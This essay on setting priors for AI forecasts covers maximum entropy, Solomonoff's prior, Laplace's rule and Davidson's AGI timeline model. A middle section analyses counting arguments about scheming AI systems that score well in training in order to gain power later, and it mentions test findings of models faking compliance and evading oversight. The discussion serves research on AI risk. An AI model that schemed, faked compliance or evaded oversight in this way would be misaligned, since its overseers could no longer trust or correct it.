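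Indifference applies when the evidence favours no possibility over another. For someone with a little more information, Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of credences is

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the credence in each possibility and Σ means that we add up the results. Entropy is zero when one possibility gets all the credence, and highest when all of them get the same. The principle is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the highest entropy. The idea is to assume as little as possible beyond the evidence.

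Suppose a die has three faces, numbered 1 to 3, and someone knows only that its rolls average 2.5. Many distributions fit, including these four.

| Distribution | Credence in 1 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| No chance of a 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Halfway between those two | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 1.299 |
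| Maximum entropy | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 1.300 |

In the last row, each credence is about 2.3 times the one before it. The third row shows that even this small problem allows a second way of being neutral. Every distribution that averages 2.5 lies on a straight line between the first two rows. If the person regards the die's true chances as unknown and spreads her credence evenly along that line, her credences for the next roll will be those in the third row. The third and last rows hardly differ here, but choosing between them is the familiar choice between being neutral about the die's chances and being neutral about its results.

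Maximum entropy can also conflict with conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* describes a case from Teddy Seidenfeld. Someone knows that a six-sided die averages 3.5, and maximum entropy gives her a credence of 1/6 in each face. She then learns that the latest roll was even. By conditionalization, her credences in 2, 4 and 6 should each be 1/3, which raises the average to 4. If she instead reapplies maximum entropy and keeps the average at 3.5, her credences are 0.466, 0.318 and 0.216. Keeping the 3.5 average seems a mistake if it described all rolls, because she now has information about this particular one. Williamson accepts that the two rules can conflict. According to Mayo, in *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, he has long rejected the view that all learning from data is conditionalization.

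Williamson has built maximum entropy into a full version of objective Bayesianism. It holds that a person's degrees of belief should be probabilities, should match physical probabilities where she has evidence of them, and should otherwise be "sufficiently equivocal" (Landes and Williamson 2015). *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan 2010) illustrates the approach with three ships, one of which has sunk. Each gets a credence of 1/3 of having sunk until we remember that one was old and in poor repair. The paper quotes Williamson as writing in 2005 that people with the same background knowledge must adopt the same probabilities. Williamson has since told Mayo that he doesn't think evidence always determines inferences uniquely.

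Whether a prior is equivocal depends on a person's language. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013) requires people to equivocate between "the basic propositions that we can express". The table applies this requirement to three forecasters who know equally little about AI but describe its future in different terms.

| What the forecaster distinguishes | Possibilities | Credence in catastrophe |
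|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 2 | 1/2 |
| No AGI, AGI without catastrophe, AGI with catastrophe | 3 | 1/3 |
| Extinction, permanent disempowerment, collapse of civilisation, none of these | 4 | 3/4 |

One could defend this dependence by saying that a language contains evidence, because people keep the words that mark useful distinctions. That is plausible for "black" and "raven" but much less so for "AI catastrophe", which each survey defines differently.

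Jaynes found that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on a chosen scale, which he called a measure. If a person knows only the quantity's range, the distribution with the highest entropy is uniform on that scale. Maximum entropy therefore gives the compute forecaster a probability of 50% if she chooses a logarithmic scale and 0.001% if she chooses a linear one.

An unlimited list of possibilities causes a different problem for maximum entropy. If AGI might arrive in any future year, however distant, no distribution is the flattest, because a forecaster can always flatten the one she has. The principle gives a definite answer if she knows the average wait, but that is the kind of thing she wanted to forecast. With an average of 50 years, the principle gives a 2% chance of arrival in each year, provided AGI has not arrived earlier, and a 26% chance of arrival within 15 years.

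Jaynes said that his method handles only testable information, meaning information for which it is clear whether any proposed prior fits it. The average of a die's rolls is testable. His example of untestable information is that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe, such as a respected researcher's alarm, is more like this untestable information than like an average.

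The method has worked well in physics, and even its failures there were useful. Around 1900 its predictions about heat and gases turned out to be wrong, and physicists eventually traced the errors to a missing piece of information, that energy comes in discrete levels. They found it because they could measure the same quantities repeatedly, which isn't possible with a catastrophe.

### Simplicity

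The natural objection to Smithson's rival hypothesis is that it is needlessly complicated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a population of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If we gave equal credence to every possible colouring of the other 900, we would be practically certain that some were not black. With only two possible colours, our credence that all of them were black would be 1 in 2^900. Simplicity is an attractive reason to favour "all ravens are black".

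A preference for simplicity leaves open how strong that preference should be. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan list several priors for fitting a curve to data. Under one of them, 2^−k, where k is 1 for a straight line, 2 for a quadratic and 3 for a cubic, a straight line starts out 4 times as probable as a cubic. Under another, proportional to e^−k, it starts out 7.4 times as probable. Both priors rank the curves in the same order, which may be enough for choosing a curve but doesn't determine how probable each one is.

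In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer can produce. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s such that no program is the beginning of another. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The prior weight of a string of data x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

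M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A forecaster predicts what comes next by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output. Anyone who uses M therefore has to approximate it.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

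K on U ≤ K on V + c.

The proof uses a program of c bits that makes U imitate V. Putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. The extra c bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2^c, so U's prior for any data is at least 2^−c times V's.

The constant does not grow with the data, so it matters little over a long series of predictions. Suppose a process with computable probabilities generates an endless series of 0s and 1s, and the shortest program for those probabilities is K bits long. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared gaps between his method's predictions and the true probabilities add up to at most 0.35 × K over the whole series. Switching to a computer on which the shortest program is 100 bits longer adds at most 35 to that limit. This is negligible over a million predictions, but the limit is no help for a single forecast, where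 the squared gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem does not specify the size of c, and even very small values can cause disagreement about AI. If the difference in length between the shortest programs for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" is eight bits greater on one computer than on another, the odds of catastrophe will differ by a factor of 256. That is slightly more than the ratio between the odds at 20% and at 0.1%, so it would reproduce the gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters. A constant of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10^30.

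A lifetime of evidence, which runs to billions of bits, swamps the constant for hypotheses that disagree about that evidence. But hypotheses that fit the past equally well and differ only about the future keep whatever ratio they started with, so a defender can't fully answer the problem by pointing out that people who forecast AI catastrophe already have this much evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate this kind of problem. In the version that Meacham uses, a thing is grue if it is green and was observed before 2020, or if it is blue and was not observed before 2020. Every green emerald seen before 2020 fitted both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The second hypothesis is more complicated in English, but it would be shorter on a computer with a built-in instruction for "grue".

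No one would choose that computer for a question about emeralds, but for AI it is harder to say which hypothesis is simpler. Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity by the shortest program that reproduces all the evidence, and that program presumably includes the laws of physics. "Life goes on much as before" is therefore not a simple hypothesis just because the sentence is short. The shortest program might go on to produce a catastrophe or a safe future, and nobody can run it to find out.

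### Known chances

David Lewis's Principal Principle has much wider support as a constraint on priors than any of these rules. Under this principle, a person who knows that the chance of A is x, and has no evidence that bears on A except through its chance, should have credence x in A. Someone who has seen how a coin landed, for instance, should no longer go by its chance of heads. Meacham considers principles of this kind a strong reason to reject the view that every coherent prior is permissible, but he adds that they still allow a wide range of priors.

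Four philosophers, including Williamson, have argued that the Principal Principle implies the principle of indifference, so that anyone who lets known chances guide her credences must also accept indifference. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes their argument, and Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, argues that the two principles conflict if chances are facts over and above what happens. For example, if a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1 is tossed once, there are four combinations of chance and result. If each gets a credence of 1/4, the credence in heads given a 0.9 chance is 1/2, but the Principal Principle requires 0.9. Huemer avoids this conflict by spreading credence evenly over the chances and then using the chances to set the credences in results.

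Under the Principal Principle, a person who doesn't know the chance of an event should set her credence to the average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.1%, and 10% sure that it is 50%, should have a credence of about 5.1%. The result depends mostly on the 10% weight, which the principle does not supply. Physicists know the chance that a radium atom will decay within a year because they have a well-tested theory and have observed vast numbers of them. Nobody has a theory like that for AI catastrophe, or a record of similar cases.

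There may not even be an informative chance to discover. If the present state of the world already determines whether a catastrophe will happen, its chance is either 0 or 1. The forecaster's credence in catastrophe should then equal her credence that the chance is 1, and setting that credence is the same problem she started with.

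## Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

One well-known argument about AI risk gets its prior by counting possibilities, in the spirit of the principle of indifference. It concerns schemers, which Carlsmith (2023) defines in *Scheming AIs* as systems that perform well in training largely to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. He gives about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would turn a system into a schemer if it is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands how its training works. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of a counting argument.

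### The strict argument and the hazy one

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Training adjusts the system in many small steps, each meant to make it slightly better at earning the reward. Carlsmith describes four kinds of system that could end up with a high score:

- A training saint wants what the developers reward, which is gold coins.
- A system with a misgeneralized goal wants something that goes along with the coins in training, such as round gold things.
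- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and collects coins because a high score will help it to gain power.

The strict counting argument then runs as follows:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has the same reason to score well.
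3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming works. A high score does little to protect a system's goals if training keeps changing them no matter how well the system scores.

Carlsmith hesitates over the step from 3 to 4. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, then 100 steps in favour of non-schemers would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The strict argument works only if training treats all high-scoring systems alike, and Carlsmith sees no good reason to assume that it does.

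He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Bob may prefer Mexican food even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might spread her credence over cuisines instead of restaurants. The same choice arises for AI systems and makes a large difference.

| What a forecaster spreads her credence over | Credence in a schemer |
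|---|---|
| Individual goals, with 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal | almost 100% |
| Schemer or non-schemer | 50% |
| The four kinds of system | 25% |

The last row matches Carlsmith's estimate, but he reached it by overall judgement, not by this calculation. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on an internet forum, compares the problem to map projections. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the apparent share of dangerous goals likewise depends on how someone lays out the possibilities.

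Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so unless someone has a strong reason to think training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. It still depends on the number of goals, though. He wouldn't give similar weight to the possibility that a system scores well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one particular goal.

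### A parody about memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI:

1. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, meaning to do well on problems outside its training data.
2. A network that has only memorized its training data can do almost anything on new problems.
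3. There are therefore more networks that memorize than networks that generalize.
4. Other things being equal, training will produce a network that memorizes.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The training data contained 992 problems, so a function that fits them can give any answer to the other 99,999,008. A function drawn at random from those that fit would get about one new problem in 19,999 right. The chance that it would get more than half right is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000, yet the network did generalize to new problems.

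Indifference over functions applies the sequence prior to sums instead of safety tests. A person with this prior gives the network a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting the next new problem right, however many it has already got right.

The count also gives the wrong prediction about network size. Wider networks usually generalize better, but the count implies that larger networks should generalize worse because they can compute more functions. A lack of bad networks doesn't explain this, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these had internal settings close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

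Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. In their view, the principle works for dice only because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up, and nobody has designed training to give every goal an equal chance. They apply the same parody to the hazy argument, since there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorize. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less.

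Carlsmith replied that a substantial credence in memorization would have been reasonable before anyone had seen how networks behave. Suppose Bob's town has ten cinemas for every golf course, and we learn that he played golf last week. Counting venues would have misled us about how he spent his free time, but that is little reason to change our guess about his dinner.

This reply works for the hazy argument. Someone who was 90% confident that networks would memorize could have dropped to 10% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 against memorization. A few correct sums would easily provide that evidence. The reply doesn't work for the strict argument, because someone who took the count of functions literally could never have learned that networks generalize.

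The success of ordinary networks is also weak evidence about scheming. A network that has only memorized its training data gets new problems wrong, but a schemer would try to solve them for the same reason that it solved the old ones. Good results on new problems are therefore about equally probable whether or not a system is a schemer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In an experiment that came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the system learned the intended one. However, the system lost points for pursuing the wrong goal once the coin moved, which gave training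 something to correct. A schemer that understood its training would collect the coin wherever it lay, so training would have no such error to correct.

Belrose and Pope therefore need a reason to think that whatever makes networks generalize also makes schemers unlikely, and they sketch two. The first is that networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. The second is that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would be bad at long chains of reasoning. This second reason is weaker now that models reason at length by writing out intermediate steps. Both are still the right kind of reason, because they concern what training does rather than how many goals there are.

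### Whether goals are basic

Huemer restricts indifference to the most basic possibilities, which offers a possible defence of counting goals. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, a forecaster may be indifferent among goals without being indifferent among behaviours, and the parallel with memorization no longer holds.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they argue that it wouldn't support the counting argument even if it were true. They call the view that goals are explanatorily basic "goal realism". Goal realism would make sense if an AI system had a general-purpose planner with a slot into which training could put any goal. They think such a design would be wasteful, because networks generally do better when training shapes the whole network for its task. On their view, a system learns many habits of behaviour, and observers may find it useful to describe those habits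 as a goal.

One of Belrose and Pope's examples is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes ways of running operations and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Someone who looked inside might conclude that the planner's goal was to avoid lawsuits and expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Belrose and Pope expect that if the planner considered more plans, it would instead choose odd ones that the second network wrongly rated as unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose later described the case against goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", needed only by readers who still accept some form of indifference.

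Carlsmith objects that goals often explain behaviour. A man who buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there represents that goal and has worked out how the ticket serves it. If AI systems plan in this way, their goals explain their behaviour in the same way. Carlsmith grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis about systems that have goals only in a looser sense.

He seems right, but a goal can explain behaviour without being basic. Something also explains why the man wants to go to New York, and an AI system's goals come from its design, its training data and the rewards its developers chose. By Huemer's rule, a forecaster should therefore spread her credence over whatever determines the goals rather than over the goals.

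### What to count instead

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who has made a counting argument of his own, objects that the parody wrongly counts functions, since many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose every program is 30 bits long. The rule for addition takes 10 bits, and the other 20 have no effect. A table of memorized answers takes 25 bits, and the other 5 determine the answers to new problems.

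| | Different functions | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for addition | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Table of memorized answers | 32 | 32 |

Counting functions favours memorization by 32 to 1, but counting programs favours addition by 32,768 to 1. Making a rule one bit shorter doubles the number of programs that contain it, so counting programs gives shorter rules more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does.

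Critics answer that a length-weighted measure isn't indifference, because it assumes that short programs are more probable. Hubinger replies that the weighting follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. But this is indifference only about the bits of one particular programming language, and nobody has shown that training a neural network resembles drawing programs at random in any such language.

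Counting programs could favour either schemers or non-schemers. Suppose 20 bits of a program store its goal, one setting of those bits gives the goal the developers intended, and every other setting gives a schemer. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by about a million to one. But if a schemer also needs 30 extra bits of code to work out why to behave well and when to stop, non-schemers outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one. One could reply that a highly capable system would already have most of the planning ability it needed, so the extra code would be short.

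A schemer would still have to spend time on the extra reasoning. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a simpler goal would save a schemer at most about a millionth of the model's parameters, while the extra reasoning would use about a thousandth of its computation. He guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saved parameters, though both may be too small to matter.

The training process provides a better measure. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers draw the starting weights at random from a distribution they chose, then adjust them by gradient descent, a step-by-step procedure that improves the network's score. The chance that a given training setup produces a schemer is therefore the total probability of the combinations of starting weights and other random choices, such as the order of the data, that lead to one. This measure doesn't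 require indifference, because the developers know the distributions they are drawing from.

Nobody can calculate that chance for a large model, but researchers have studied the simpler question of whether a network would generalize if its weights were picked at random until they fitted the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated this for small networks that recognize handwritten digits, a task where guessing would get 10% right. The table gives the results for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights.

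| Training examples | Typical accuracy with random weights that fit | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

So counting weight settings gives a much more accurate prediction than counting functions, which would predict accuracy of about 10% on new digits. But it still misses some of what gradient descent does. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified model of neural networks, that random weights are enough to generalize when a network is deep relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth.

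In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that randomly initialized weights would produce a network that behaves almost identically to a given one. This probability was lower for a network deliberately trained to generalize badly than for a normal one. They hope such estimates might eventually help detect scheming, but the research so far has not compared schemers with non-schemers.

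Until someone can make that comparison, counting goals is a poor substitute for it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* considers all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, and most would be little more than lumps of brain. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution doesn't select DNA at random. The paper still treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

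### Deceptive behaviour in tests

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly observed advanced models deceiving people in tests, for example by faking compliance or evading oversight. These findings matter more than any count of goals, but a forecaster has to weigh them by their likelihood ratio, like other evidence. A scheming system might well behave this way, but so might a system whose only goal is a high score on its current task. Carlsmith points out that the second kind of system can also fake good behaviour.

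Suppose the findings are three times as probable if training tends to produce schemers in more capable systems as if it does not. Someone who started at 25% should then move to 50%, and someone who started at 0.1% should move to 0.3%. (Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are not quite about the same claim, since his assumes a capable, goal-directed system and theirs covers future AI in general.)

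The findings don't show that counting goals was a good way to choose a prior, because someone who expected scheming on the grounds that politicians and job applicants hide their motives would make the same update. They also don't support the near-certainty that the strict argument implies, because tests would turn up some deceptive models even if only one capable system in ten were a schemer. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model isn't a schemer, since a schemer would try to pass.

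### How much weight the hazy argument can bear

The strict argument fails because it assumes without justification that all high-scoring systems are equally likely. The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming. Carlsmith calls it a move towards "agnosticism rather than conviction", which seems right.

A forecaster can make the counting argument more precise by estimating the probability that training resembles a random draw from the goals that score well. Suppose she puts this at 10%, and thinks a schemer is almost certain if training does resemble such a draw and 5% likely if it doesn't. Her credence in a schemer should then be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. If she lowers the 10% to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. She can't get either the 10% or the 5% from counting goals, so the argument doesn't determine whether her credence should be 5%, 25% or 50%.

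The counting argument does make very low estimates harder to justify. To keep her credence in a schemer at 0.1%, a forecaster must be at least 99.9% confident that training is not like a random draw from the possible goals, and almost as confident that it won't produce a schemer in some other way. Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't justify that much confidence, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against scheming. A forecaster who starts at 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111 against scheming to reach 0.1%, and that evidence has to come from studying what training does.

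## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

Nobody has ever built AGI, so a forecaster who took its past frequency as its chance would conclude that it cannot happen. The same method would make someone who had seen three sunrises certain of a fourth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids both mistakes, and forecasters still use it to set priors for events without precedent. For AGI, the rule gives about a 20% chance of arrival by 2036, but it does so by assuming that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year of the field's start in 1956, which few people would accept.

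### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that every year of AI research has the same chance p of producing AGI, and that nobody knows what p is. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. For any given p, the probability of n years in a row without AGI is (1 − p)^n. Conditionalizing on those years gives each value of p a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, which favours small values. The credence that AGI will arrive in the next year is the average of p under these new weights:

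Suppose an event has not occurred in n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of producing it. If the prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the event occurs on the next trial is ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. These imaginary observations are called virtual successes and virtual failures.

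The derivation doesn't need infinitely many possible values of p. Zabell (1989) considers the infinity unnecessary and sometimes misleading, and begins with a finite version of the rule. The frequency prior over three safety tests was a small example of the finite version. After two passes, it gave the third test a 3/4 probability of passing, which is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2).

AI research began in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 65 calendar years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/67 chance for 2021, a slightly lower chance for 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance of no AGI in any of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is

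66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82 = 66/82 = 0.80,

which leaves a 20% chance that it arrives. The product keeps shrinking towards zero as more years are added, so the rule also implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

### Years, months and days

Before any trials, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first one. Someone at the Dartmouth workshop who followed it, treating each year as a trial, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule also doesn't specify how long a trial is. If each day is a trial, the chance of no AGI in the first year is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 365/366, or 1/366, so the chance that it arrives that year is 365/366.

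| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 91% | 19.5% |
| One month | 92% | 99.2% | 19.7% |
| One day | 99.7% | 99.97% | 19.8% |

The last column hardly changes, because 65 years contain many trials on any of these definitions. Davidson argues that the problem still remains. A more realistic estimate for 1956 would have started with a much lower chance per year, which would also lower the forecast for 2036.

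A uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a forum essay, points out that such a prior assigns the same probability to a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as to one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes rarely succeed, but it is hard to think of a reason to expect a rate in the second interval.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, modify the rule so that its estimate doesn't depend on the length of a trial. They illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

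Their solution is to drop trials and assume that events arrive at some unknown average rate λ per year. The chance of no event in t years is then e^(−λt). Since the choice between months and years shouldn't matter, Jaynes's argument about lengths gives a prior proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years,

chance of no event in the next t years = [T/(T + t)]^S.

The formula works if the event has happened at least once. If S is 0, it gives 1, so a forecaster using it would be certain that AGI will never arrive. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which changes the exponent from 0 to 1. For AGI, the chance of no arrival by 2036 is then 65/(65 + 16), or about 80%, so the chance of arrival is again 20%.

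They give two further arguments for the added success, one of which is that Laplace's rule gives the same answer as its trials become infinitely short. But exactly one virtual success isn't needed just to make the answer independent of the unit of time. With half a virtual success, the formula becomes the square root of 65/81, which is also the same in months or years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 10%.

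This choice matters less for events with a longer history. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between 2022 and 2030. Based on only the last three such earthquakes, their prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Based on the fourteen since 1906, their prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

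The time-invariant rule is as optimistic at the start as the original rule. After one day without AGI, it gives a 50% chance of AGI on the next day. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month, even though everyone knows that most buildings last much longer. Sevilla and Erdil likewise warn that their rule does badly when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

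### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the series of trials but lets the forecaster choose how optimistic to be at the start. He replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, in which each value of p has a weight proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Here v is the number of virtual successes and b the number of virtual failures. Laplace's rule is the case where both are 1. A forecaster who uses Davidson's model has to choose four inputs:

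- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first unit of effort would have produced AGI. It equals v/(v + b).
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the forecast. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v).
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, or some amount of research or computing power.

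Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. In that case b is 1/f − 1, and the same kind of product as before gives the chance of no AGI in the next m trials after n failures:

(1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule, and the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 66/82, as before. Davidson's central value of f for a calendar year is 1/300. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is then (299 + 65)/(299 + 65 + 16) = 364/380, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%.

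The length of a trial no longer affects the estimate, provided that the forecaster adjusts f to match. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with yearly trials is equivalent to 299 virtual years of failure, or 3,588 virtual months, so f is 1/3,589 with monthly trials. The chance of AGI is still 1/300 in the first year and 4.2% by 2036.

The number of virtual successes is harder to choose by looking at history, so Davidson asks which updates seem reasonable. If f is 1/100 and fifty years pass without AGI, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, which he considers far too large a drop after failures that were not very surprising. With ten it falls only to 1/105, which would make sense for someone who already knew quite precisely how hard AGI was. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When f is 1/300, moving from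 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The start date also matters little. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since then equally would cut the forecast to 0.2%, but technology advanced much more slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%.

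### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability has by far the largest effect. The table uses yearly trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

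(An explainer, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That is roughly his chance of AGI by 2036 with yearly trials. A first-trial probability of 4% would have led to a forecast of 15%.)

The middle column is easier to form an opinion about, and Davidson uses it to relate f to the history of four reference classes.

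| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | About 1/300, or 1/50 if one is optimistic | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
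| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About a 1 in 170 chance each year that an open conjecture is resolved | About 1/170 | Least informative |

His list of eleven technologies contains only successes, which makes scientific fields look more successful than they are. To allow for this, he assumes that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, which gives a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He uses the second class to check for absurd results. If every field with a grand aim got a high first-trial probability, the model would predict a huge number of transformative inventions in the next decade.

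Davidson favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, calls all four arguments fairly weak, and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. That alone would put the 4.2% figure anywhere from 1.6% to 8.9%. His 1/300 is still better grounded than the 1/2 from Laplace's rule, because he can say what would change his mind, such as a fuller list that included failed projects.

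The formula also shows that past failures give only limited support to scepticism about AGI. Even if the first-trial probability were close to 1, the 65 failures would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 only to about 20%. Adding the weighted years since 5000 BC would reduce it to between 5% and 7%. Within this model, a forecaster can reach a lower figure only by having thought AGI very hard before the research began. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the failures make almost no difference, because the chance of success in any sixteen-year period was only 1.6% to begin with.

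Past failures lower a forecast more when the forecaster allows that AGI might be impossible. Suppose she gives 20% to impossibility and 80% to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gave only a 1/66 chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, so by then her credence that AGI is impossible should be 94%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1%. If she had instead started with a first-trial probability of 1/100, her credence in impossibility would have risen only to 29%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%. Greater optimism in 1956 therefore leads to a lower forecast now. Davidson treats this as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities, since 65 years of failure shouldn't make anyone nearly certain that AGI is impossible.

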